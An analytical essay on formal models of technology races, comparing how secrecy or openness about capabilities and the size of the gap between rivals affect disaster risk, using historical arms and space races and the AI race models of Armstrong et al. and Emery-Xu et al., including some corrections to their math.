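# How Information and Capability Gaps Affect Risk in Historical Technology Races

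## What a technology race is, and the table of four cases

A technology race is a competition between states or firms to build a new technology first. The standard example is the race for the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Races for satellites and long-range missiles followed in the 1950s, and the leading AI companies are in one now. Racers can often gain time by skipping tests and safeguards. When the technology is dangerous enough, a mistake hurts rivals and bystanders as well as the racer who made it.

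How much care a racer gives up may depend on what it knows about its rivals. Suppose a government learns that a hostile neighbour is two years away from a new weapon. Hurrying gains it little if its own programme needs another ten years, but if its programme also needs two, a six-month safety review could let the neighbour finish first. A government that knew nothing about its neighbour's progress might assume the worst and hurry anyway. Does learning of a rival's progress make the race safer or more dangerous, and does the answer depend on how far apart the two sides are?

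Two formal models reach different but compatible results on whether hidden information makes a race safer, because they assume different games. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI and finds the least danger when no team knows anyone's abilities, including its own. It calls such knowledge an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread raises the expected harm. In this model each team chooses its level of care once, so it can use knowledge of a rival only to judge how hard it must compete. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. It finds that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when the firms' newest work stays hidden until release, because a firm that speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival sees this and responds.

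### "How much?" and "How soon?"

*Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) defines an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. In a quantitative race, each side builds more of what it already has, as France and Germany did when they kept enlarging their armies between 1871 and 1914. In a qualitative race, each side tries to replace its weapons with a new and better type, so the main question is how soon it can do so rather than how much it can build. Huntington compared a quantitative race to a marathon and a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. A technology race is a single round of a qualitative race, in which firms as well as states can compete.

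His account of the first ironclad warships suggests how news of a rival can affect such a race. France laid down four ironclads in 1858 and two in 1859, while the British Admiralty went on ordering timber. In February 1861 the British learned that France had started on ten more, and they responded with a programme for nine. That May France still had fifteen ironclads built or under construction against Britain's seven, but by 1866 Britain was ahead, nineteen to thirteen. The news made Britain hurry when it was behind, but Britain also had the larger industry and could expect to catch up.

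Real competitions often mix the two kinds. The Soviet-American missile competition began as a race to get a working intercontinental missile and became a race to have more of them.

Huntington asked which races end in war, and he thought qualitative races were less likely to because each innovation pulls the rivals back towards equality. His argument does not carry over to accidents, because in some later models two rivals cut corners most when they are nearly equal and know it.

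### The terms of the trade-off

The table of four cases comes from one of those later models. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied two states racing for a powerful and dangerous military technology. Much of the paper's vocabulary comes from Armstrong and colleagues. The article appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online in November 2023 and in print in 2024.

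Each competitor starts with a *capability*, which is the skill, knowledge and resources it brings to the race. It then chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Capability minus safety gives its *performance*, which determines its chance of winning. The winner builds the technology. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

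A made-up example shows the temptation to cut safety. The leader has a capability of 0.9 and the laggard 0.6, so the *capability gap*, or lead, is 0.3. If the leader puts 0.5 into safety, its performance is 0.4. If the laggard puts in only 0.1, its performance is 0.5. The laggard is then more likely to win than the leader, but if it wins, the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

The benefit of this manoeuvre depends on *decisiveness* (m), or how strongly a small performance advantage raises the chance of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a competitor with a performance advantage of $d$ wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-md})$. The laggard in the example has an advantage of 0.1. At m = 0 the winner is random, so the laggard gains nothing by giving up safety. At m = 5 it wins about 62 percent of the time, and at m = 50 about 99 percent. Their historical example of rising decisiveness is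 the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the remaining work would take.

*Enmity* (e) measures how bad a rival's victory is for the loser. A competitor values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards the rival's success as no better than a disaster. The United States feared a German bomb and, Emery-Xu and colleagues presume, would have taken smaller risks if its competitor had been Britain. In the numerical example, with e = 0.9, the laggard can expect 0.1 from racing recklessly (a 10 percent chance of a success worth 1) and 0.05 from letting the leader go ahead (a 50 percent chance of a success worth 0.1), so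 it prefers to gamble. With e = 0.5, the leader's 50 percent chance of success is worth 0.25 to the laggard, which then does better to let the leader go ahead.

Those figures assume the leader's level of safety stays fixed, but a real leader would cut some of its own safety, and the laggard would then respond. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices at which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, and it isn't necessarily good for anyone. Armstrong and colleagues describe two teams reaching equilibrium in steps, each cutting a little safety in response to the other, until the added risk of another cut would outweigh what either team gained in the race.

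The *capability spread* (μ) is the top of the range from which capabilities are drawn. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to performance, which matters little when rivals' capabilities range from 0 to 10 but can decide the race when they range from 0 to 0.5.

Both models then compare three states of knowledge:

- **Unknown information.** Nobody knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this: organisations knew what resources they had, but had no idea how hard the problem was.
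- **Private information.** Each competitor knows only its own capability. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out.
- **Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability, whether from open demonstrations, such as the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, or from very good spies.

### Two risks, and two gaps

"Risk" has two meanings in this literature, and the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, involved both. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues found this very improbable, but some worry lasted until the first test in 1945. This was a *disaster risk*, the chance that a technology built with too little safety harms everyone. Albert Einstein had urged the American government to look into the bomb, but he said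 in 1947 that he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail to build one. His remark concerns *entry risk*, the chance that a race or a build-up begins or speeds up.

Information can push entry into a race and the risk of disaster in different directions. News of a rival's breakthrough might bring a country into a race it would otherwise have ignored, and the country might then run a careful programme. Secrecy might keep that country out while the states already racing, unsure of each other, grow careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues model only disaster risk, taking budgets, and therefore entry, as given. They note that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme, and suggest that later work could model states that may stay out. A historical case that shows only that a government started or accelerated a programme is therefore weak evidence for what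 the model predicts.

The gap needs the same care, because governments act on the gap they believe exists. Huntington reports that in 1914, German estimates gave the French army 121,000 more men than the German army, while French estimates gave the German army 134,000 more than the French. Each side believed it was behind, so at least one was wrong. The error in the missile race was even larger. By 1957 the United States Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues give figures for 1961 of four Soviet missiles and forty American ones, so the United States was ahead, at least in deployed missiles.

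Neither public nor private information describes a successful bluff, or an intelligence service that errs in one direction for years. Under public information, the believed gap and the real gap are the same by definition. Under private information, a competitor does not know its rival's capability but does know the range it comes from, so its guesses are right on average.

### The table

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases, sorted by what the competitors knew and by the size of the gap between them. They rate how much risk the laggard took on in each case, relative to the others.

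| Information | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Low (South African nuclear programme) | High (intercontinental missile race) |
| Public | High (space race) | Low (Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

The missile race is rated high because of American fears. In October 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to persuade the Americans that they had lost, but he did not back up the claim. The United States thought it was well behind and built over a thousand missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible proof of a large Soviet lead might have made the Americans hold back.

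Emery-Xu and colleagues find restraint in the case where information is public and the capability gap is large. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits states without nuclear weapons not to build any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Most nuclear powers' stockpiles are public knowledge, so a newcomer can see how far behind it would start. Even states with the technical means to join the race, such as Argentina and Brazil, have stayed out. North Korea did not, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to high enmity.

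When the gap is small, the article predicts that publicity will have the reverse effect. The American government gave its satellite programme low priority until October 1957, when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite. President Eisenhower then raised the priority of the delayed Vanguard satellite project, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months after Sputnik. In the corresponding secret case, South Africa pursued nuclear weapons from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Rivals that did not know they had fallen behind did not start programmes in response, though the article does not name these rivals.

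On this account, openness raises the laggard's risk when the gap is small and lowers it when the gap is large, so neither openness nor a close race is dangerous in itself. Four cases, with one in each cell, can only illustrate this claim. The space race differs from the South African programme in much more than publicity, and any of those differences might explain the ratings. Several ratings also seem to reflect a decision to start or to hurry, with little about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

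The table is also limited to races between states, although firms race far more often than governments do. It leaves out the leader's behaviour as well. In the basic version of the model, only the winner's safety counts, so a reckless laggard does harm either by winning or by frightening the leader into cutting corners too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to watch the laggard first. Participants' position in the race shaped their choices, and unsafe development became attractive when it offered a way to recover from a disadvantage.

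Four views compete to explain when races turn dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues represent the view that knowing less is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold that openness is safer unless small advantages decide the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the size of the lead and the hostility between the rivals matter most. In their account, a laggard gambles if it is both capable and bitterly hostile, and otherwise waits. Others blame mistaken beliefs and the domestic interests that profit from a build-up. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Haydn Belfield and a co-author warn against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that fits a state's security situation badly. The disagreements are largely about questions that history can help answer: whether hiding a capability calms a rival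 or alarms it, whether close rivals who can see each other cut corners, whether states that know they are far behind hold back, and how often the gap that set off a race was real.

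## The view that knowing less is safer

The claim that ignorance makes a race safer rests mainly on the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. The model can be solved by hand, so it's fairly easy to see how the result follows and which assumptions it needs.

Any number *n* of teams can compete. Each draws its capability at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s. The team with the highest performance always wins, and the chance of a disaster depends only on that team's safety level. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ as how hard the technology is to build relative to how hard it is to make fully safe.

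### What each team chooses

A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε slightly raises its chance of winning, but it also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. When two teams have the same safety level s and enmity e, winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more than losing.

Under unknown information every team is in the same position, so all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, which is worth εse/μ. The cost is ε/n. The two balance when

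$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If that comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. The disaster risk is 1 − s.

Under private information a team with capability x knows that it will win if all the others are weaker, which has probability $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has a lot to lose by cutting safety. A weak team wins so rarely that extra risk costs it little. The equilibrium is

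$$s(x) = \frac{x}{K}, \qquad K = en - e + 1$$

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, K is 2, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25 and a team with 1.5 chooses 0.75. The most capable team always wins. Averaged over all the capabilities the winner might have, the disaster risk is

$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)K} \ \text{ if } \mu < K, \qquad \frac{K^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} \ \text{ if } \mu \ge K$$

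Under public information only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must choose a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, and that is the level the leader chooses. Suppose e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. The leader can then afford a safety level of 0.4. The second team would have to drop below 0.2 to win, and a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1 is no better than a 40 percent chance of a success worth 0.5. Once the lead is as large as e, the leader can be completely safe. The average risk over all possible gaps is

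$$1 - \frac{\mu/e}{n+1} \ \text{ if } \mu < e, \qquad 1 - \frac{\mu/e}{n+1}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{e}{\mu}\right)^{n+1}\right] \ \text{ if } \mu \ge e$$

### When private information is the more dangerous

These formulas give the following disaster risks for four example races.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability spread (μ) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
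| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

The first row shows the result the paper is known for, that each step up in knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing take every precaution because they don't know whether they are weak or have a close rival, either of which could lead a team to gamble.

In the second row, private information is riskier than public information, the reverse of the first row. Enmity and the capability spread are both half their first-row values. For a given number of teams, the public risk depends only on the ratio μ/e, so it stays at 41.7 percent. Under private information, the teams are half as capable on average, but K falls only from 2 to 1.5, so they choose less safety than in the first row. Lower enmity helps less under private information because K never drops below 1, so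 even when teams hardly mind losing, one with a capability of 0.5 gives up about half its safety.

Public information can be safer than private information when μ and enmity (e) are both low, according to the body of the paper. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own is therefore too strong. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the paper's formulas show that public information is safer when μ is below 5/3 and private information is safer when it is above.

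At high values of μ, private information is much safer. Under private information, a reckless winner must be weak, and a weak team wins only if all the other teams are weak too. With n teams, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Under public information, the winner can be reckless whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams and e = 1, doubling μ from 10 to 20 cuts the risk under private information to a quarter, from 1.3 to 0.3 percent, but only halves the risk under public information, from 9.7 to 4.9 percent.

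All these figures are averages over many possible races. Under public information, both teams know the real gap, and the risk varies widely from race to race. In the first row, a quarter of the races have a gap larger than 1 and carry no risk. The other three quarters have an average risk of about 56 percent.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous under unknown and public information. Under private information, the effect depends on μ. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. With μ = 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues still don't recommend splitting teams up, because it would help only in very specific situations and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. They think encouraging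 groups to merge is more useful.

### Which assumptions matter

In this model, the team with the higher performance always wins, however small its lead. Under public information, the second team can work out exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the higher performance always wins. When some luck also affects the outcome, they find public information safer than private information, except when decisiveness is high.

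A second assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues defend it partly by defining the winner to include a careless team that builds a disastrous AI first. But a losing programme can also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk caused by a leak from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory. The leak would have been just as deadly if the Soviet programme had been far behind its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, whatever the teams know, a race becomes more dangerous as overall safety depends more on the loser.

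Dropping this assumption might strengthen the case for ignorance. Under unknown information all teams choose the same level of safety, while under private information the loser is never more careful than the winner and is usually less careful. If the teams' choices stayed the same, giving the loser's safety some weight would make private information look riskier without changing the risk under unknown information. But their choices would probably change, since each team could then rely on the other's precautions.

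The biggest practical problem is that unknown information is rarely attainable. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what states know, since a real state is likely to have at least some understanding of how to build the technology. A government can hide its test results from a rival, but it can hardly run a programme without looking at them itself. In most races, then, the choice is between private and public information, and in the model neither is always safer. Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging teams to share more when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep what they know secret when either is higher. Nobody has measured μ or enmity for a real race, so it is hard to tell which advice applies to any particular one.

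Armstrong and colleagues published a slightly more cautious version in *AI and Society* in 2016. They now end the abstract by saying that the model points the way to safer development if its results persist in more realistic models.

### Other arguments for secrecy

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) had already argued more broadly that true information can do harm. Bostrom developed the race model with two others, so this is hardly an independent opinion, but several of the arguments are different.

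His *unveiling hazard* is the closest match to the unknown-information case. Some arrangements work only while people don't know their own position. People will share the cost of insurance if nobody knows who will fall ill, and the rich may support a social safety net less if they are sure their grandchildren will never need it. Similarly, competitors might accept strict safety rules before they know who is ahead and reject them afterwards.

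Some theoretical evidence counts against applying this to races. Bova and colleagues extended the 2013 model with a "windfall clause", a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from the technology. The pledge makes losing less painful, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. They compared firms that decide on the clause before any leader has emerged with firms that decide once everyone's capability is public. Firms that knew everyone's capability were often willing to make a wider range of pledges.

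Bostrom's *enemy hazard* concerns technical knowledge that leaks to an adversary. Suppose a country has a large military lead but can't keep secrets for more than about one generation of weapons. If it invents new generations faster, its rival will acquire them faster too, and both will have more destructive weapons sooner without the gap between them growing. Bostrom suggests that a country with far superior conventional forces might be wise not to rush to a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one. Even if no designs leak, showing that a bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. But the race model concerns knowledge of who is ahead rather than of how to build the technology, and a government could publish its budget and progress while keeping its designs secret.

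A more developed argument for ambiguity comes from economics. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power that everyone knows to be armed and a small power that starts without advanced weapons. The small power can pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and the big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove, which won't attack, a hawk, which will, or an opportunist, which would attack an unarmed country but not an armed one. The small power doesn't know which type it faces.

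If everyone always knows whether a small power is armed, opportunists attack whenever it is unarmed, so it always tries to arm. If it keeps inspectors out, their uncertainty gives it some protection even when it is unarmed, and it has less reason to pay for weapons. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". Their example is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt abroad because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies to attack.

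The model assumes a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. This gives an armed small power a reason to hide its weapons, because showing them could convince the big power that it faces such a leader and provoke the attack they were supposed to deter. Without this assumption, an armed country might be expected to show its weapons, which would expose everyone who refuses inspection as unarmed.

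Whether ambiguity helps depends on the cost of weapons, which Baliga and Sjöström measure as

$$\kappa = \frac{k}{\sigma\gamma}$$

Here k is the cost of the programme, σ the chance that it succeeds, and γ the value of the weapons to the small power if it is attacked. When κ is high, the small power would not arm even if it could hide nothing, so ambiguity does not benefit the big power. When κ is low, the small power will very probably arm in either case, and opportunists would rather have inspections so that they know when they can attack at little risk. Ambiguity reduces arming enough to make every type of big power better off only when κ is in a middle range. Even then the small power may be worse off, because some opportunists attack in the mistaken belief that it is probably unarmed. There must also be a real chance that the small power will arm, since otherwise nothing would deter an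 attack.

This supports secrecy as a way to lower entry risk. It has no bearing on disaster risk, since nobody in the model chooses how carefully to build a weapon. The model also fits a country that hides whether it has a finished weapon, as South Africa did, better than one that hides how close it is to having one. Baliga and Sjöström leave programmes with several steps to future work, and note that a country partway to a weapon may be vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack.

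### The cost in trust

Secrecy has drawbacks that none of these models include. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. He also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders, so they have their own reasons to see publication as a threat. Bostrom does not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and thinks the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing.

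For the race model, the most important drawback of secrecy is that it can interfere with building trust, which makes agreements between teams harder to reach. Armstrong and colleagues mention this in a footnote. Elsewhere in the paper they recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies and merging projects, all of which are difficult between teams that hide their work from each other.

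Their formulas give a rough idea of how much secrecy could raise the risk by keeping enmity high. For two teams with μ = 2, the disaster risk is 33.3 percent under private information if secrecy keeps enmity at 1, and 22.9 percent under public information if openness lowers enmity to 0.5. In this example, openness reduces the risk as long as it lowers enmity from 1 to below about 0.76.

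## The view that openness is safer unless small advantages decide the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher performance always wins, so even a tiny lead settles the race. In real research, a team that is behind can still make a discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in a summary of their work for the Effective Altruism Forum, give the example of graphite, which Enrico Fermi was the first to use to slow neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Soviet scientists, who were behind overall, had already made the same discovery but failed to apply it. The three added luck to the 2013 model and concluded that openness about capabilities is usually safer than secrecy, and more dangerous only when a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory.

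### A race with luck in it

The game keeps the rules of the 2013 model, with two states as competitors, but luck now helps determine the winner. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-md})$, the *logistic contest function* already given for decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.2 wins about 55 percent of the time at m = 1, 77 percent at m = 6 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m approaches infinity, the higher-performing state's chance of winning approaches 100 percent, and the game becomes the two-team version of the 2013 model.

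Economists often use similar contest functions to study innovation. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one that depends on the difference between the two rivals' performances because they think this gap matters in real races. Scientists in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme said that a rival's potential to catch up led them to favour speed over safety.

A high m suits a technology that improves on an existing one, where everyone knows roughly what more effort will achieve, while a low m suits a search through many ideas, few of which will work. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the article, applies this distinction to AI. The value of m is probably high if developers can reach a transformative system by adding computing power to known methods, and lower if they still need to find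 the right algorithm.

The payoffs are the same as before. A state with safety s faces a rival with safety s′, and its expected payoff is

$$Ps + (1-P)(1-e)s'$$

Suppose the state cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its performance rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by mP(1 − P)ε. Each extra win is worth s instead of (1 − e)s′. Against this, the cut costs it Pε, because a disaster is now more likely in the races it would have won anyway. When both capabilities are public, the gain and the cost balance at

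$$s = (1-e)s' + \frac{1}{m(1-P)}$$

with a maximum of 1. A state is therefore more careful when its rival is careful, when decisiveness is low and when it will probably win.

For two equal rivals who know they are equal, P is one half and s = s′, so each chooses a safety level of 2/(em), again with a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they take every precaution when m is below about 2.2. Each chooses 0.56 at m = 4 and only 0.11 at m = 20.

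In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues say that even moderate uncertainty about the path of development keeps close rivals from a dangerous race to the bottom. That seems too reassuring. At m = 4, a lead of 0.2 wins only 69 percent of the time, so luck still matters a good deal, yet two equal and hostile rivals would still face a 44 percent risk of disaster.

### What disclosure does

Disclosing capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and rivals who learn that they are close cut safety to get ahead. The balance above gives these results for m = 6 and e = 0.9:

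| Known capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 72% | 46% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 85% | 10% |

Most of the improvement comes from the leader. A state that is well ahead can be careful and still usually win. The laggard is slightly more reckless when it is far behind than when the two are level, but its recklessness matters less because it wins less often.

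Under private information, neither state can adjust to the gap between them. A weak state takes risks without knowing whether its rival is out of reach, and a strong state stays fairly careful even if its rival is just as strong. Whether public or private information is safer on average depends on whether public information adds more risk in close races than it removes in lopsided ones.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that decisiveness (m) can change whether public or private information is safer, because states respond to it more strongly when they can see each other's capabilities. When two rivals are level, a small change in performance has its largest effect on who wins, so they react sharply to any change in m. With very high decisiveness, equal rivals abandon safety, while at m = 5 and e = 1 they each choose a safety level of 0.4. Under private information, the winner and the loser are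 usually far enough apart that a little luck rarely changes the result, so the states have less reason to change their behaviour. As decisiveness falls from a very high level, risk should therefore fall faster under public information than under private information.

### The published simulation

The article's main simulation uses a capability spread (μ) of 1.44 and an enmity (e) of 0.9. When m is near 0, a state gains almost nothing by cutting safety, and the race is safe whatever the states know. As m rises, private information is the most dangerous condition until m = 6, where public information becomes more dangerous.

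The differences are modest. The draft's figures for expected safety imply a disaster risk at m = 4 of 36 percent under private information and 31 percent under public information. At m = 7 the figures are 45 and 47 percent. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside these numbers, but the simulation they come from uses 0.9.)

Very high decisiveness might be expected to widen the difference, but in this example it removes it. The 2013 formulas from the previous section give the risks as m grows without limit. Under private information the risk is

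$$1 - \frac{2\mu}{3(1+e)} = 1 - \frac{2.88}{5.7} \approx 49.5\%$$

and under public information it is

$$\frac{e}{\mu} - \frac{e^2}{3\mu^2} = 0.625 - 0.130 \approx 49.5\%$$

The two differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In the published example, openness adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk at m = 7 and almost none in the limit. But the added risk depends heavily on the capability spread. If μ is 2 instead of 1.44, the limiting risks are 30 percent under private information and 38 percent under public information.

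Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a general condition for when openness is riskier in the limit, but it contains what looks like a misprint. When μ is at least 1 + e, the private risk is (1 + e)²/3μ² and the public risk is the expression above. Public information is therefore riskier when

$$\mu > \frac{(1+e)^2 + e^2}{3e}$$

The article and the draft both print (e + 1)³ instead of (1 + e)². With an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is about 2.4 in the printed version and about 1.7 in the corrected one. For a race with μ = 2, which falls between these thresholds, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 18.8 percent under private information and 22.9 percent under public information. Openness is therefore more dangerous in that race, contrary to the printed version. Neither version applies directly to the main simulation, because 1.44 is less than 1 + e.

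Unknown information is never riskier than private information, at any level of decisiveness. As in the 2013 model, a state that doesn't know it is weak has less reason to gamble. Under private information weak states do gamble, and strong states are not cautious enough to offset the added risk. In the limit, with the simulation's values, every state chooses a safety level of 0.8 under unknown information, while even the most capable state possible chooses only 0.76 under private information.

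### A doubt about the private-information results

The switch at m = 6 depends on a shaky calculation of the risk under private information by Emery-Xu and colleagues. In the game they describe, a state chooses its safety knowing only its own capability, and luck comes afterwards. The proof in the draft instead adds the luck to the rival's capability and lets the rival choose its safety as if it knew the total. A lucky rival would then choose more safety, which would offset some of its luck, so luck would affect the result less than it should. Small advantages would therefore matter more than the stated value of m implies, and the calculation would exaggerate the risk. The published article uses the same formula for private information.

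The error appears large enough to matter. Under the formula, a state with capability 0.72 chooses a safety level of 0.53 at m = 4. If its rival also follows the formula, the state would get a higher payoff by being more careful, so the formula does not describe an equilibrium. A rough numerical solution using the stated payoffs gives a private risk of a little over 20 percent at m = 4 and about 40 percent at m = 7. Both are below the public risk, which the shortcut does not affect.

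If that is right, openness is more dangerous on both sides of the supposed switch. The calculation is approximate and covers only one combination of μ and e, so it doesn't show that decisiveness never changes which condition is safer, but it does mean that the published simulation is weak support for the claim that it does. The more limited claim that openness can be safer still stands, because the 2013 formulas imply it when enmity and the capability spread are both low.

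### Careless losers, bitter rivals and different regimes

The model also allows the loser to affect the danger, which the 2013 model did not. Overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's level has a weight of γ, which is between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's has a weight of 1 − γ.

The previous section raised the possibility that states would relax if they could rely on each other's precautions. They do. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, since each state bears the full cost of its own care in lost performance but shares the benefit. Under unknown information and very high decisiveness, each state chooses

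$$s = \frac{\mu\,[\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-e)]}{2e}$$

with the usual maximum of 1. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, reducing γ from 1 to 0.5 lowers safety from 0.8 to 0.44, which raises the disaster risk from 20 to 56 percent.

When states know their own capability, the loser tends to be the weaker and less careful of the two, so giving its choices more weight adds to the danger. If enmity is below its maximum, this is partly offset because weak states become more careful when their choices matter even if they lose. Moderately strong states then become the most reckless, and they win more often than weak ones. In simulations at m = 5 and m = 10, risk rises under all three information conditions as the loser's share grows.

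If only the winner can cause a disaster, a regulator should worry mainly about a weak state that gambles and gets lucky. If losers can cause one too, the forum summary recommends paying more attention to the most capable competitors and giving them reasons not to shirk, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

Higher enmity never makes a race safer in the model, and usually makes it more dangerous. Two equal rivals at m = 5 take every precaution when enmity is 0.4, but choose a safety level of only 0.5 when it is 0.8. Enmity increases the danger most when decisiveness is high and the loser's choices also matter. In such races the danger can approach its maximum even when enmity is fairly low.

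Enmity in this sense depends on the technology as well as the relationship between the states. Even bitter rivals would lose little if the other side built a slightly better tank or fighter jet first, so Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in such races. The same two states have a much stronger reason to take risks when the weapon could upset the balance of power.

In their last extension, they assume that democracies regard a disaster as worse than autocracies do, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. A race then becomes more dangerous as autocracies become more common, partly because a democracy facing a reckless autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. The mathematics shows only that states take fewer risks when they fear disaster more. It does not show that democracies fear a technological accident more than autocracies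 do, and caution about battlefield casualties is indirect evidence that they do.

### From the model to the table

The private information row in the table of four cases needs some interpretation. A state cannot respond to a gap it cannot see, so its choice depends only on its own capability.

The table avoids this problem by assuming a capable leader. If the leader's capability is high, a laggard close behind is also strong and therefore careful, while one far behind is weak and takes risks. The size of the gap therefore predicts the laggard's behaviour but doesn't cause it.

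The missile race is an awkward example for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the United States took risks because it believed it was low in the range of capabilities. But it believed this because it overestimated the Soviet Union, and the model's definition of private information does not allow for such an error.

The table's row for public information shows a laggard taking little risk when it knows it is far behind, but in the model that depends on enmity. As m grows without limit, the laggard's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's, so it never exceeds 1 − e, however large the gap.

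Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.4 and the laggard has either 1.3 or 0.3. In the limit, these are the chances of a disaster if the laggard were to build the technology at its chosen level of safety:

| Enmity (e) | Information | Laggard close behind (1.3) | Laggard far behind (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Private | 13% | 80% |
| 0.5 | Public | 90% | 50% |
| 0.9 | Private | 32% | 84% |
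| 0.9 | Public | 99% | 90% |

With an enmity of 0.5, the pattern matches the published table, although a 50 percent risk is not low. With an enmity of 0.9, the value used in the main simulation, the distant laggard is more reckless when it can see the gap than when it cannot, the opposite of the table's prediction.

Lower decisiveness doesn't solve the problem. When m is finite, the safety level of a state that knows it is hopelessly behind approaches (1 − e) + 1/m. At m = 6 and e = 0.9, this is 0.27, compared with 0.37 if the two states were level. At e = 0.9, a state that knows it is hopelessly behind is more careful than an equal rival only when m is above about 12.

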